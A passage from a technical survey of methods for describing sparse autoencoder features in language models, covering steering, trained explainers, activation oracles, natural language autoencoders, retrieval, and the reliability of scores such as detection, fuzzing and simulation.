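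Steering can also correct some mistakes that come from relying on top images. If a feature responds to branches, and most photographs of branches in the dataset contain birds, a description written from the top images may be about birds. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 features on which the overlap scores of the two methods differed most. For InternVL3, descriptions based on top images with heatmaps named animals instead of backgrounds for 125 of these features (41.7%). The hybrid reduced this number only to 117. Masking the inactive parts of the images reduced it to 19, and combining the mask with the hybrid reduced it to 13. Masking can therefore prevent most of these errors without steering if the activating images are already available.

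The steering descriptions improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 12 billion to 27 billion parameters, with the encoder unchanged. They were also a useful check on the descriptions from top images, which generally scored higher the more closely they resembled the steering description of the same feature.

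## Models trained to explain injected features

Untrained injection requires a model to process a direction from a middle or late layer as if it were a word, which it wasn't trained to do. Several groups have therefore trained models for this task. They collect thousands of labeled features, inject each feature's direction into a prompt, and adjust some of the model's parameters until it tends to produce the right label. The trained model can then describe unlabeled features, including dead ones, using one short prompt for each.

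The explainer needs no corpus after training. But its training labels usually come from a language model that has read activating examples, which limits what we can conclude from a good score.

### Fine-tuning on existing labels

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used SAE features from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, with labels from Neuronpedia. They inserted each decoder direction into a question at the embedding layer, where a word's vector would normally go, and trained a copy of the model to answer with the label. Training minimises

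loss = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | d, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where d is the direction and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the label. If the label is "city names" and the model gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91.

The test used 1,550 features that the explainer had not seen. A judge model rated how closely each description matched Neuronpedia's label, and the ratings were rescaled to 0–100. The trained explainer averaged 76.2. The untrained model averaged 40.1, even with the best of five attempts at different scales. A third method, which copied the label of the most similar direction in the training set, averaged 58.5. The trained explainer therefore does more than look up similar features, although lookup alone achieves a large part of its score.

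A second measure is the correlation between a feature's real activations and the activations a simulator model predicts from the description. The trained explainer scored 45.1 and Neuronpedia's labels scored 43.3. The difference is small, and Li and colleagues had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, but the result suggests that the explainer's descriptions were at least as good as the labels it learned from.

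### Does a model explain itself best?

Li and colleagues tested whether a model has privileged access to its own internals, meaning that it can be trained to explain them better than another model can. They trained several other models on the same Llama-3.1-8B features. Some needed a matrix to translate Llama's vectors into their own space. The table also has a column for full activations, the complete residual stream vectors from ordinary text.

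| Explainer | Match with labels | Simulator score, SAE features | Simulator score, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix starts random | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix fitted beforehand | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |

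Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen or the much larger 70B Llama did, especially on full activations, but its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, explained it just as well. Fitting the matrix in advance nearly tripled the 70B model's score on full activations. Much of the advantage could therefore come from similar internal vectors, as Li and colleagues also propose, rather than from a special ability of a model to observe itself. For SAE features, the 70B model with a fitted matrix came within about two points of Llama-3.1-8B on one measure and matched it on the other.

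The advantage was larger when labels were scarce. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the total, Llama reached 71% of its final score on one SAE measure and 80% on the other, while Qwen reached 35% and 24%. A few tens of thousands of labels may therefore be enough if the explainer starts from the model under study.

In two further tests, the researchers trained explainers on experimental results instead of labels. In the first, they copied part of the internal state from a run on a prompt such as "Rome is the capital of" into a run on "Paris is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the model's next word would change, and to what. A trained Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for untrained Qwen. In the second test, the explainer had to predict what would happen to Qwen's answer to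 a multiple-choice question if a hint were missing, and the same three models scored 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%. A copy of Qwen probably answers such questions much as the original does, so it could do well on the hint test without any insight into internal states. Still, both tests show that an explainer can learn from measured effects. The same approach could in principle teach it how a feature affects the model's output, which the Neuronpedia labels mostly leave out.

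### Training only an adapter

Fine-tuning changes the model that does the explaining. Pepper and colleagues leave it unchanged and train a small adapter that alters the direction before injection. The simplest useful version is

f(h) = αh + b,

where h is the direction, α is a single number and b is a vector. With h = (0.6, 0.8, 0), α = 5 and b = (1, 0, 2), the model receives (4, 4, 2). Every feature gets the same α and b, so the adapter can't memorise individual labels. For Llama-3.1-8B, it has 4,097 parameters.

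The vector b accounts for about 85% of the reduction in loss achieved by the best adapter. It contains no information about any particular feature, and when Pepper and colleagues injected it without a direction, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of the 85% therefore probably comes from learning that style. Learning the style is still useful, since the untrained model kept writing dictionary definitions. But the loss depends on matching the labels' wording as well as their meaning, so the 85% overstates how much b helps the model get the meaning right.

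Larger adapters were not always better. An adapter with 16.8 million parameters, which could transform every direction freely, reached a loss of 0.64 on the SAE features used in training but 1.74 on new ones. On new features, the simple adapter had a loss of 1.79 and the best intermediate design had a loss of 1.62.

An adapter improved the explanation of the feature for event-handling code, which the untrained model had defined differently at each scale. The feature's existing label, which 50 other features shared, was that the assistant should complete a code snippet. Only 2% of the texts written to fit that label activated the feature. With an adapter, the model described event listeners and callback functions at all three scales, and 98% to 100% of the texts written to fit those descriptions activated the feature.

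Pepper and colleagues chose that example for its clarity, but the averages also favour the adapter. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, texts written from the adapter's descriptions activated the feature 69.7% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the existing labels and 60.4% when the method could choose from the original label and five paraphrases. The 60.4% figure is the fairer comparison, because the adapter also had six candidates to choose from. When a judge had to recognise activating passages from the description, the adapter did better than the labels on the 70B model but tied with them on one set of features from the 8B model.

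A model can outperform the labels it learned from. Pepper and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through noisy points, where the line can be closer to the truth than most of the points are. Thousands of other labels can outweigh one that is wrong by accident, but they can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

### SAEVerbalizer

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, inject the direction at the layer where the SAE found it and train only the layers after that. At each of the last four tokens of a fixed prompt, they replace the activation h with

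h′ = h + α n̄ (d / ‖d‖),

where d is the decoder direction, n̄ is the average length of the activations at those four tokens and α sets the relative strength. If the average length is 50 and α is 0.2, the program adds a vector of length 10. The original activation stays in place, and the strength adjusts automatically to the size of the model's activations.

The researchers trained three sizes of Gemma 3 to explain injected features, using labels from Neuronpedia. They first checked 200 features from one layer by hand. For 155 of them, the examples that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 had accurate labels. The researchers therefore had a language model filter the data, keeping only features with consistent examples and a specific label that fitted those examples.

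The features in the three test sets also passed the filter. The first set has 1,000 features that met the same standard as the training data. The other two sets met a stricter standard. The second has 200 features from the start of the dictionary, where these SAEs place the features most important for reconstruction, and the third has 1,000 from the whole dictionary. A judge model decided whether each description agreed with Neuronpedia's label. The results below are for the 27-billion-parameter model.

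| Layer | Training labels | Same standard as training | Strict, start of dictionary | Strict, whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | None | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 36.4% | 74.0% | 41.3% |
| 16 | 12,000 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 49.2% |
| 16 | 48,000 | 52.3% | 80.5% | 56.1% |
| 31 | 12,000 | 39.4% | 62.0% | 39.6% |
| 40 | 12,000 | 40.3% | 55.5% | 37.1% |
| 53 | 12,000 | 24.5% | 46.0% | 20.2% |

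Most of the gain came from the first 1,500 labels. Agreement was much lower at layer 53, probably in part because few layers remain after it to turn the direction into words. Each layer also has its own SAE, so layer 53's features may be harder to describe. The problem was worse in the smallest model, which had 3.9% to 7.0% agreement at its last tested layer.

These percentages don't apply to all SAE features, because the filter removed those with inconsistent examples or poor labels. The judge was also lenient, accepting a description that was broader or narrower than the label, or merely had a strong direct association with it.

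Unlike untrained injection, the method was not sensitive to scale for α between 0.1 and 1, where agreement changed by no more than about three percentage points on any test set. At 0.01, agreement fell to between 16% and 45%. Meng and colleagues used the same α in training and testing each time, so the result means that a designer doesn't have to search for the right strength, but it doesn't show that a finished explainer would work at a different one.

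Without further training, the 27B explainer could also explain features from a smaller SAE at the same layer, with agreement of 56.5% to 65.9%. It could explain features from the smaller Gemma models too, using a matrix that translated vectors between models. It explained the 1B model's features slightly better than the 1B model did, but was worse than the 4B model at explaining the 4B model's features. A more capable explainer can therefore sometimes make up for the disadvantage of working on another model's vectors.

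### Why the untrained score is so low

Untrained Gemma gave sensible definitions of many features in the 2024 self-explanation study, but SAEVerbalizer's untrained baseline scored only 1% to 3%. The two studies used the method very differently. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried 32 scales for each feature and kept the most promising answers, while SAEVerbalizer's baseline had one attempt at a fixed strength. The SAEVerbalizer prompt also has no placeholder word for the direction to replace. Instead, it includes a statement that an intervention will change the model's hidden states, and the program adds the direction at a fairly low strength to the last few tokens.

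The yardsticks differ as well. Kharlapenko and colleagues often judged definitions by hand, including for features where the definition and the Neuronpedia label disagreed. In SAEVerbalizer's test, a definition that disagrees with the label scores nothing. Studies that let the untrained model try several scales found a much smaller gap:

| Study | Measure | Untrained model's attempts | Untrained | Trained |
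|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, 27B | Agrees with the Neuronpedia label | One | 1.2–2.5% | 52.3–80.5% |
| Li and colleagues, 8B | Similarity to the Neuronpedia label, with partial credit | Best of five | 40.1 | 76.2 |
| Pepper and colleagues, 8B | Texts written from the description activate the feature | Best of six | 36.4% | 59.2% |
| Pepper and colleagues, 70B | Texts written from the description activate the feature | Best of six | 48.1% | 69.7% |

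Training helped in every case. The jump from about 2% to more than 50% is so large mostly because one untrained set-up worked badly, so the other rows better indicate how much training improves on a careful untrained search.

### When an explainer learns from the labels it agrees with

Agreement between two methods is strong evidence that a label is correct only if the methods are unlikely to make the same mistakes. A trained explainer is likely to repeat the mistakes in its training labels. Suppose Neuronpedia's labels tend to name the topic of a passage even when the feature responds to punctuation within it. The explainer will learn to name topics too, and a judge that compares its explanations with the labels will count the shared mistake as agreement. Similarly, if the labels leave out how a feature affects the model's output, the explainer won't be trained to describe it.

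SAEVerbalizer gets no examples for a new feature, so it must use information in the direction itself to match the label. A match therefore shows that the direction contains information about the text that activates the feature, but it doesn't confirm that the label is right.

Meng and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't establish correctness and that the explainer may inherit errors. They attribute that risk to their choice of training data, not to the method, and say that labels could come from elsewhere, such as agents that test their own descriptions. This is reasonable, but they haven't yet built an explainer trained on such labels.

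The researchers also give cases where the explainer's description differed from the reference label. Neuronpedia described one feature as lasting, enduring and eternal states, but the explainer wrote "forever", which was the most strongly activating token in every example. The explainer described another feature as a "gu-" prefix, and that feature activates at the start of "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Untrained injection had missed this kind of spelling pattern in the "Char" feature. When the researchers injected a feature for river names and one for overflowing together, the explainer wrote "river overflow", so it wasn't just repeating stored labels.

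These are selected examples. In the first test set, nearly half of the descriptions disagreed with their references, and the study doesn't report how often the explainer was right rather than the reference.

One way to reduce the dependence is to change the training signal. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a feature's activations to guide repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point. For the event-handling feature, activation feedback would favour "event listeners" over the existing label, "complete a code snippet". This feedback would not reward a correct account of what the feature does to the output. Meng and colleagues, who developed SAEVerbalizer independently, could not compare the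 two systems directly because they found no public copies of SAEExplainer's trained models or data.

An adapter can also be trained without SAE labels. Pepper and colleagues trained one on vectors from prompts about Wikipedia topics, paired with descriptions of those topics. On two sets of SAE features, texts written from its descriptions activated the feature 39.3% and 47.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% and 36.4% for the untrained model and 36.6% and 50.8% for the existing labels. Because this adapter never learned from SAE labels, its agreement with one is much better evidence for that label than agreement from an adapter trained on them. But it was less reliable overall. When a judge had to recognise activating passages from the descriptions, the adapter's did worse than the untrained model's on the one set tested.

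### Describing one activation on one text

A feature label describes one direction across many texts. Other trained explainers describe residual stream vectors at particular tokens of a particular text. Each vector contains many features, along with whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Its description can therefore include combinations of features, or information specific to the text, that no single label would cover. A feature for locks in multithreaded code has the same label wherever it is active, but a description of one vector might include the model's prediction that this program will get stuck. The description doesn't identify which direction carries that information, so it can't replace a feature label for someone who wants to steer the model or count how often a concept appears.

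In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about injected activations. An oracle receives one or more vectors at placeholder tokens, followed by a question such as whether the text is positive. They scaled each vector to the length of the existing activation after the second layer and added it there, which corresponds to α = 1 in the SAEVerbalizer formula. Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. Training Qwen3-8B took ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

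An oracle can also receive an SAE feature's direction. Karvonen and colleagues tried adding feature descriptions to the training data, but the results were mixed, so they left the descriptions out. Pepper and colleagues later trained a small oracle only on SAE labels. Texts written from its descriptions activated the feature 62.3% of the time, slightly more often than texts written from their adapter's descriptions (59.2%).

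Natural language autoencoders, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, need no correct answers for most of their training. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the design. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few fragments of English. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the English back into a vector. Both first learn from summaries of the text before each activation, written by Claude. Then they train together to make the reconstruction match the original. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained,

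FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 100 and the reconstruction gives an error of 30, the FVE is 0.7. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached about 0.6 to 0.8.

### Invented claims

Both kinds of tool produce made-up answers. Karvonen and colleagues report that oracles often guess wrongly and usually answer even when they have little information, because they were never trained to express uncertainty.

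Šekrst and Geld argue that the training goal for autoencoders allows false descriptions. The reconstructor only needs a description that picks out the right vector, and a false one can do this if the verbalizer uses it consistently. If the verbalizer wrote "Berkeley" for every text about Cornell, the reconstructor could learn to turn "Berkeley" back into the Cornell vector. The first stage of training and a penalty for drifting away from it keep the descriptions readable but don't make them true.

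*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) gives a real example much like this one. The text announced a Korean language programme's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The autoencoder correctly described a university event that promoted Korean but placed it at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, so a reader could trust the general theme but not the details.

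They tried to fix this by having a judge model reward true claims and penalise false ones. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, mentioning only a "likely university setting". When they added it for just 50 steps after the usual 500, checkable claims became substantially more accurate and a vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The autoencoder also became somewhat less sensitive to injected concepts. The judge did not reward or penalise claims that nobody can check against the text, such as those about the model's intentions, though investigators often care about these most.

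Zhao and colleagues' system, AVPO, reconstructs the source text from an activation, and another model then answers questions using only the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the reconstruction already lacked the information. DPO training rewarded reconstructions that preserved the gist, the details, and the names and numbers. On Llama-3.1-8B, four rounds of training raised the share of information recovered from 0.46 to 0.61, while the best of the other trained explainers scored 0.49. But the share of highly repetitive reconstructions also rose, from 0.6% to 28.4%, and the model that supplied the rewards also did the final scoring.

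### More than the input text?

Reconstructing a passage is a useful test, but the reconstruction doesn't help someone who already has the passage. A tool that describes activations is worth using only if it reveals something a careful reader of the text would miss.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this with models they had fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people, such as a favourite food or board game. They gave each model only a person's name and asked an oracle about the facts. The oracle had never learned them, so it couldn't infer them from the name. Open models' oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained models, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered a little information that was not in the text. The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations, because the fine-tuned models could answer open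 questions about them but did no better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

Pepper and colleagues looked for intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. For example, to complete a sentence about the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, the model might first represent "Plato", a name that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Their adapter found the missing name in 91% of 500 prompts, compared with 56% for untrained injection. However, the name counted as found if it appeared in just one description, with ten descriptions generated at every layer and token. In the prompts where both methods succeeded, only about 4% of the descriptions contained the name. The explainer could have recovered "*The Republic*" from the activation and then inferred "Plato" on its own, but the test with fictional people rules this out.

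Bazzani and Mossing tested autoencoders on texts that don't state their author's age group, their historical period or the writer's native language. Qwen3-8B guessed these attributes more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text, for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions brought out information that Qwen had failed to report, but a better model could infer most of it from the text.

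An autoencoder can also repeat the text instead of interpreting the activation. One version, which received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the source, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor given the text of those 12 tokens instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full system. Bazzani and Mossing write that such quotations could in principle carry much of the information the reconstructor needs, but they judge from their other tests that this isn't currently a major problem. They also found that longer training kept improving reconstruction while some other abilities declined, including identifying the historical period.

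Predicting behaviour may be even harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several activation-based tools, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Developers still use autoencoder descriptions in audits before releasing models, where the descriptions can suggest what to investigate.

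Some causal evidence suggests that the descriptions can be right about information not yet in the text. In a test that Šekrst and Geld describe, an autoencoder's description at the end of a line of verse said that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed a vector from each version, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld say that a similar test shows a causal connection between the state and the output, but doesn't settle whether the state is a belief, an instruction or a tendency to produce certain words.

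### Retrieval without training

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether any of this training is necessary. They argue that an SAE or an activation oracle is like a compressed database of the activations and texts used to train it. Compression loses information, and adding a new subject requires retraining. Their alternative, HARP, keeps the database uncompressed and lets a language model search it.

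The database contains 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, each stored with the surrounding text. To explain an activation a, HARP retrieves the most similar ones, and the language model looks for a common theme in their texts. It averages the activations that fit the theme to get a direction u of length 1, then removes that direction:

a′ = a − (a · u)u.

With a = (3, 4, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the dot product is 5, and subtracting 5u from a leaves the remainder (0, 0, 1). Searching with the remainder can reveal a second theme that the first had hidden. For one activation, HARP found the themes of song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits this way. Each theme comes with its passages and direction, so a person can check it or steer with it, which isn't possible with an oracle's answer.

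In the main test, each method listed five concepts from the average activation of a passage, either a summary of a US congressional bill or a short Wikipedia text. HARP's lists covered 1.9 times as much of the passages' content as labels from an SAE, and 1.6 times as much as an activation oracle's lists. Between 24% and 31% of the oracle's concepts duplicated earlier ones.

Two things favoured HARP. First, its original database had few legal texts and did poorly on the bills, so the researchers added legal texts that didn't overlap with the test. They made no similar change to the SAE or the oracle, although being able to add documents easily is an advantage of HARP. Second, the oracle was trained on the activations of individual tokens, so the average of a whole passage was an unusual input for it.

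The test leaves open whether training helps explain single SAE features. Li and colleagues found that a trained explainer beat a much simpler form of retrieval, copying the label of the nearest known feature, by 76.2 to 58.5. If a feature is active in HARP's database, searching with its decoder direction would return passages much like the activating examples on a dashboard, so retrieval largely amounts to reading those examples. A dead feature may have no good matches. A trained explainer can still describe it, but there will be no activating text to check the description against.

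## Scoring an explanation

Two methods can agree on a label that is wrong, so researchers also test labels against the feature. In most tests, a judge model reads the label and predicts something the researcher can measure, such as which passages activate the feature. Accurate predictions give the label a high score, but on each test, labels with certain kinds of mistakes can still score well.

### What the judge predicts

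In simulation, the judge uses the label to predict the feature's activation on each token. Given the earlier label "words for delay, especially in transport" and the sentence "the train is running late again", the judge should predict a high value for "late" and zero for every other token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

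Detection is simpler because the judge only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the researcher marks some tokens and the judge decides whether the marks are in the right places, such as on "late" rather than "train". Paulo and colleagues, who introduced both scores, point out that a label with the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

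In a generation test, like those in the studies of SAGE and of trained adapters, passages are written to fit the feature's label, and the researcher counts how many of them activate the feature.

All four of these tests concern the input side. Intervention scoring concerns the output side. The researcher steers the feature while the model writes, then measures how much more probable the judge finds the label after reading the steered text:

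score = average of [ln p(label | steered text) − ln p(label | normal text)].

If the label has a probability of 0.02 after steered text and 0.001 after normal text, the difference in log probability is ln 20, or about 3. Very strong steering can make a model write the same thing every time, which is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at equal steering strength, measured by KL divergence.

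They also estimated what the input-side scores cost with 100 passages per feature and how well the scores agreed with human ratings of 81 labels. Embedding scoring, the cheapest, compares a vector for the label with vectors for the passages and needs no judge.

| Score | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
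| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.32 |

The human raters judged how well a label described individual passages, so they probably gave high ratings to some labels that were too broad.

Input-side and output-side scores can disagree about a feature. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated. One feature there made the model write words associated with reputation, but its detection score was only 0.6. A low detection score can therefore mean that the feature is easier to describe by its effects.

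### A broad label with a good score

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages, and most of those 100 are about dogs. The label "animals" fits 90 of the 100, but it also fits 810 passages on which the feature is inactive.

If a feature is active on 100 of the 10,000 passages in a corpus, and its label fits 900 passages, including 90 of the active ones, the label's precision is 10%. A typical detection test, however, uses equal numbers of active and inactive passages, say 100 of each. A judge that applies the label perfectly will accept 90 of the active passages and about 8 of the inactive ones, since the label fits 810 of the corpus's 9,900 inactive passages, or 8.2%. The judge is therefore right about 182 of the 200 passages, or 91%.

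The table compares "animals" with a better label, "dogs", which fits the same 90 active passages and only 10 inactive ones.

| Measure | "animals" | "dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced detection | 90.9% | 94.9% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 10% | 90% |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Correlation, balanced sample | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Correlation, all 10,000 passages | 0.28 | 0.90 |

The better label has nine times the precision but gains only four points on balanced detection. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests each neuron on ten active and ten inactive passages, so four points is less than one passage, and the test would be a poor way to choose between two labels for the same neuron. The average over its 100 neurons was still enough to separate a sparse model, at 0.866, from a dense one, at 0.565.

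Correlation has the same problem when the sample is balanced, so changing the formula isn't enough. Including near misses in the sample helps, as it does in labelling. If half of the inactive passages were about other animals, "animals" would score about 68% and "dogs" would still score about 95%.

Real labels have this flaw too. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the overly broad label "stop", for a feature much like EleutherAI's "don't stop" example, got a high simulation score, and warns that the problem gets worse in larger SAEs, whose features are more specific. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured precision and recall using regular expressions, which a program can match exactly. About half of the features had near-perfect descriptions, with F1 above 99.5%, and the rest had descriptions that were too broad to varying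 degrees.

The corpus may also lack near misses. The same paper describes a hypothetical feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the label "Tom" will get a perfect score.

### Tests of the scores

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 measures by damaging correct labels. They started with a list of the inputs that fit the right concept. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the list to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound measure's score should fall in both cases. A measure passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units.

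They also tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, using units whose meaning they knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. The last column gives this result, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Fell after removal | Fell after addition | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
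| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |

Balanced accuracy fails because most concepts are rare, and for a rare concept it barely penalizes a label that is too broad. If a perfect label fits a share p of the inputs, broadening it to fit twice as many lowers balanced accuracy by p / (2(1 − p)). That is 0.005 for a concept in 1% of inputs and a negligible 0.0005 for one in 0.1%. The same change lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the concept is. Since most SAE features are active on less than 0.1% of text, this failure matters more for them than for ordinary neurons.

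However, balanced accuracy ranked known labels almost as well as F1 did. Most of the wrong labels in that test probably described different concepts, which are easier to reject than a slightly broader version of the right one. Balanced detection is therefore a reasonable way to find labels that are completely wrong.

The result for correlation is more worrying, because simulation normally uses "top-and-random" inputs, a mixture of the most strongly activating passages and random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) had already reported that simulation scores were clearly lower on random passages alone, though SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives on those passages.

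Generation tests have the opposite bias. A researcher knows that the generated passages fit the label but doesn't know which other passages do, so the test can't measure recall. For example, the label "greyhounds" could get a perfect score for the dog feature. Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on such tests alone.

### FADE's four measures

No single test covers everything, so *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines four measures, three for the input side and one, faithfulness, for the output side.

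| Measure | What it compares | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on passages written to fit the label and on random passages | The label is too vague or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Activations on natural passages that fit the label and on those that don't | Fitting passages don't activate the feature more strongly |
| Purity | The feature's strongest activations and the label | The feature is also active on other things |
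| Faithfulness | Text written with the feature at different strengths and with it switched off | Steering doesn't produce the labelled concept |

Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula, |2A − 1|, where A is the probability that a passage that fits the explanation activates the feature more than one that doesn't. If A is 0.95, the score is 0.9. For responsiveness, a language model first rates each natural passage as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all, and Puri and colleagues discard those rated "partly".

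Purity is average precision. The program ranks the natural passages by activation, computes the precision at each passage that fits the label, and averages these values. If the fitting passages are ranked first, second and fourth, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92.

For faithfulness, the researchers steer at several strengths and record how often the concept appears in the output. The score is

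(R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀),

where R_max is the highest share at any strength and R₀ is the share with the feature switched off, and any negative result counts as zero. If steering raises the share from 10% to 55%, faithfulness is 0.5. The feature that activates on "cat" and promotes "cute" could score well on the first three measures with the label "cats" and badly on this one. That would be a good reason not to steer with the label, but not a reason to doubt it as a description of the input.

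One feature in the study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity but low on clarity, because passages written about belts didn't reliably activate the feature. A generation test can therefore catch an overly broad label that tests on natural passages miss, although it would favour one that is too narrow.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives a similar case. Passages written from Neuronpedia's label, about web development instructions, didn't activate the feature. Passages written from a description of the Dart programming language and some of its libraries activated it more strongly than any of Neuronpedia's examples did. This is one of two cases chosen to illustrate the method, but it shows how large the difference can be.

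Puri and colleagues also checked Llama-3.1-8B neuron labels that another group had optimised for simulation. Many had high simulation scores but low purity. The top tenth by simulation score did only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Selecting features by one score can therefore lower their quality on another.

### High scores from untrained models

A good score doesn't show that the model learned anything interesting. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE and often got similar results for trained and randomised Pythia models. The fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model (6.9 billion parameters) but differed more in smaller ones.

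As a control, they gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Fuzzing scores then fell almost to chance, so the score depends on whether there is a pattern to describe.

In the untrained models, the pattern comes from the input tokens. One feature was active on the word "papers", and its label described this. That label deserves a high score even though the model had learned nothing.

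Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models with another measurement, how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features were active on many different words but still had accurate labels. In random models most features remained specific to one or a few tokens. The spread isn't a direct measure of abstraction, and the researchers don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. They recommend running the same pipeline on a randomised model as a baseline.

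### Scores without reading the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found another missing baseline in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. The pipeline cuts passages around the strongest activation, so that activation was on the middle token in 91.3% of the active passages. A program that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

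Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the pipeline's code and had to infer their positions in the inactive passages. If those positions were random, the program would score 0.880, still higher than the language models. A rule that used only the number of marks scored 0.969 and didn't depend on the inferred positions.

The language models probably weren't using the shortcut. They rarely followed it where it gave the wrong answer, though there were only 16 such passages for each judge. The stored scores may therefore be sound, but comparing them with a chance level of 0.5 is misleading. Chen recommends reporting the best score a program can get without the label. Shuffling the labels between features is another useful control. On ordinary text cut at random points, one judge's simulation score was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

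### Repeating the test

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two models several times, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value near 1 means that features mostly keep their scores, and a value near 0 means that the differences are mostly noise. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M, then for Apertus-8B.

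| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of active passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

van der Ben and colleagues call detection the most stable score and fuzzing unreliable. That is a fair summary of three rows, but fuzzing was more reliable than detection when only the draw changed. No score was reliable in that case. The ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, for both simulation and detection.

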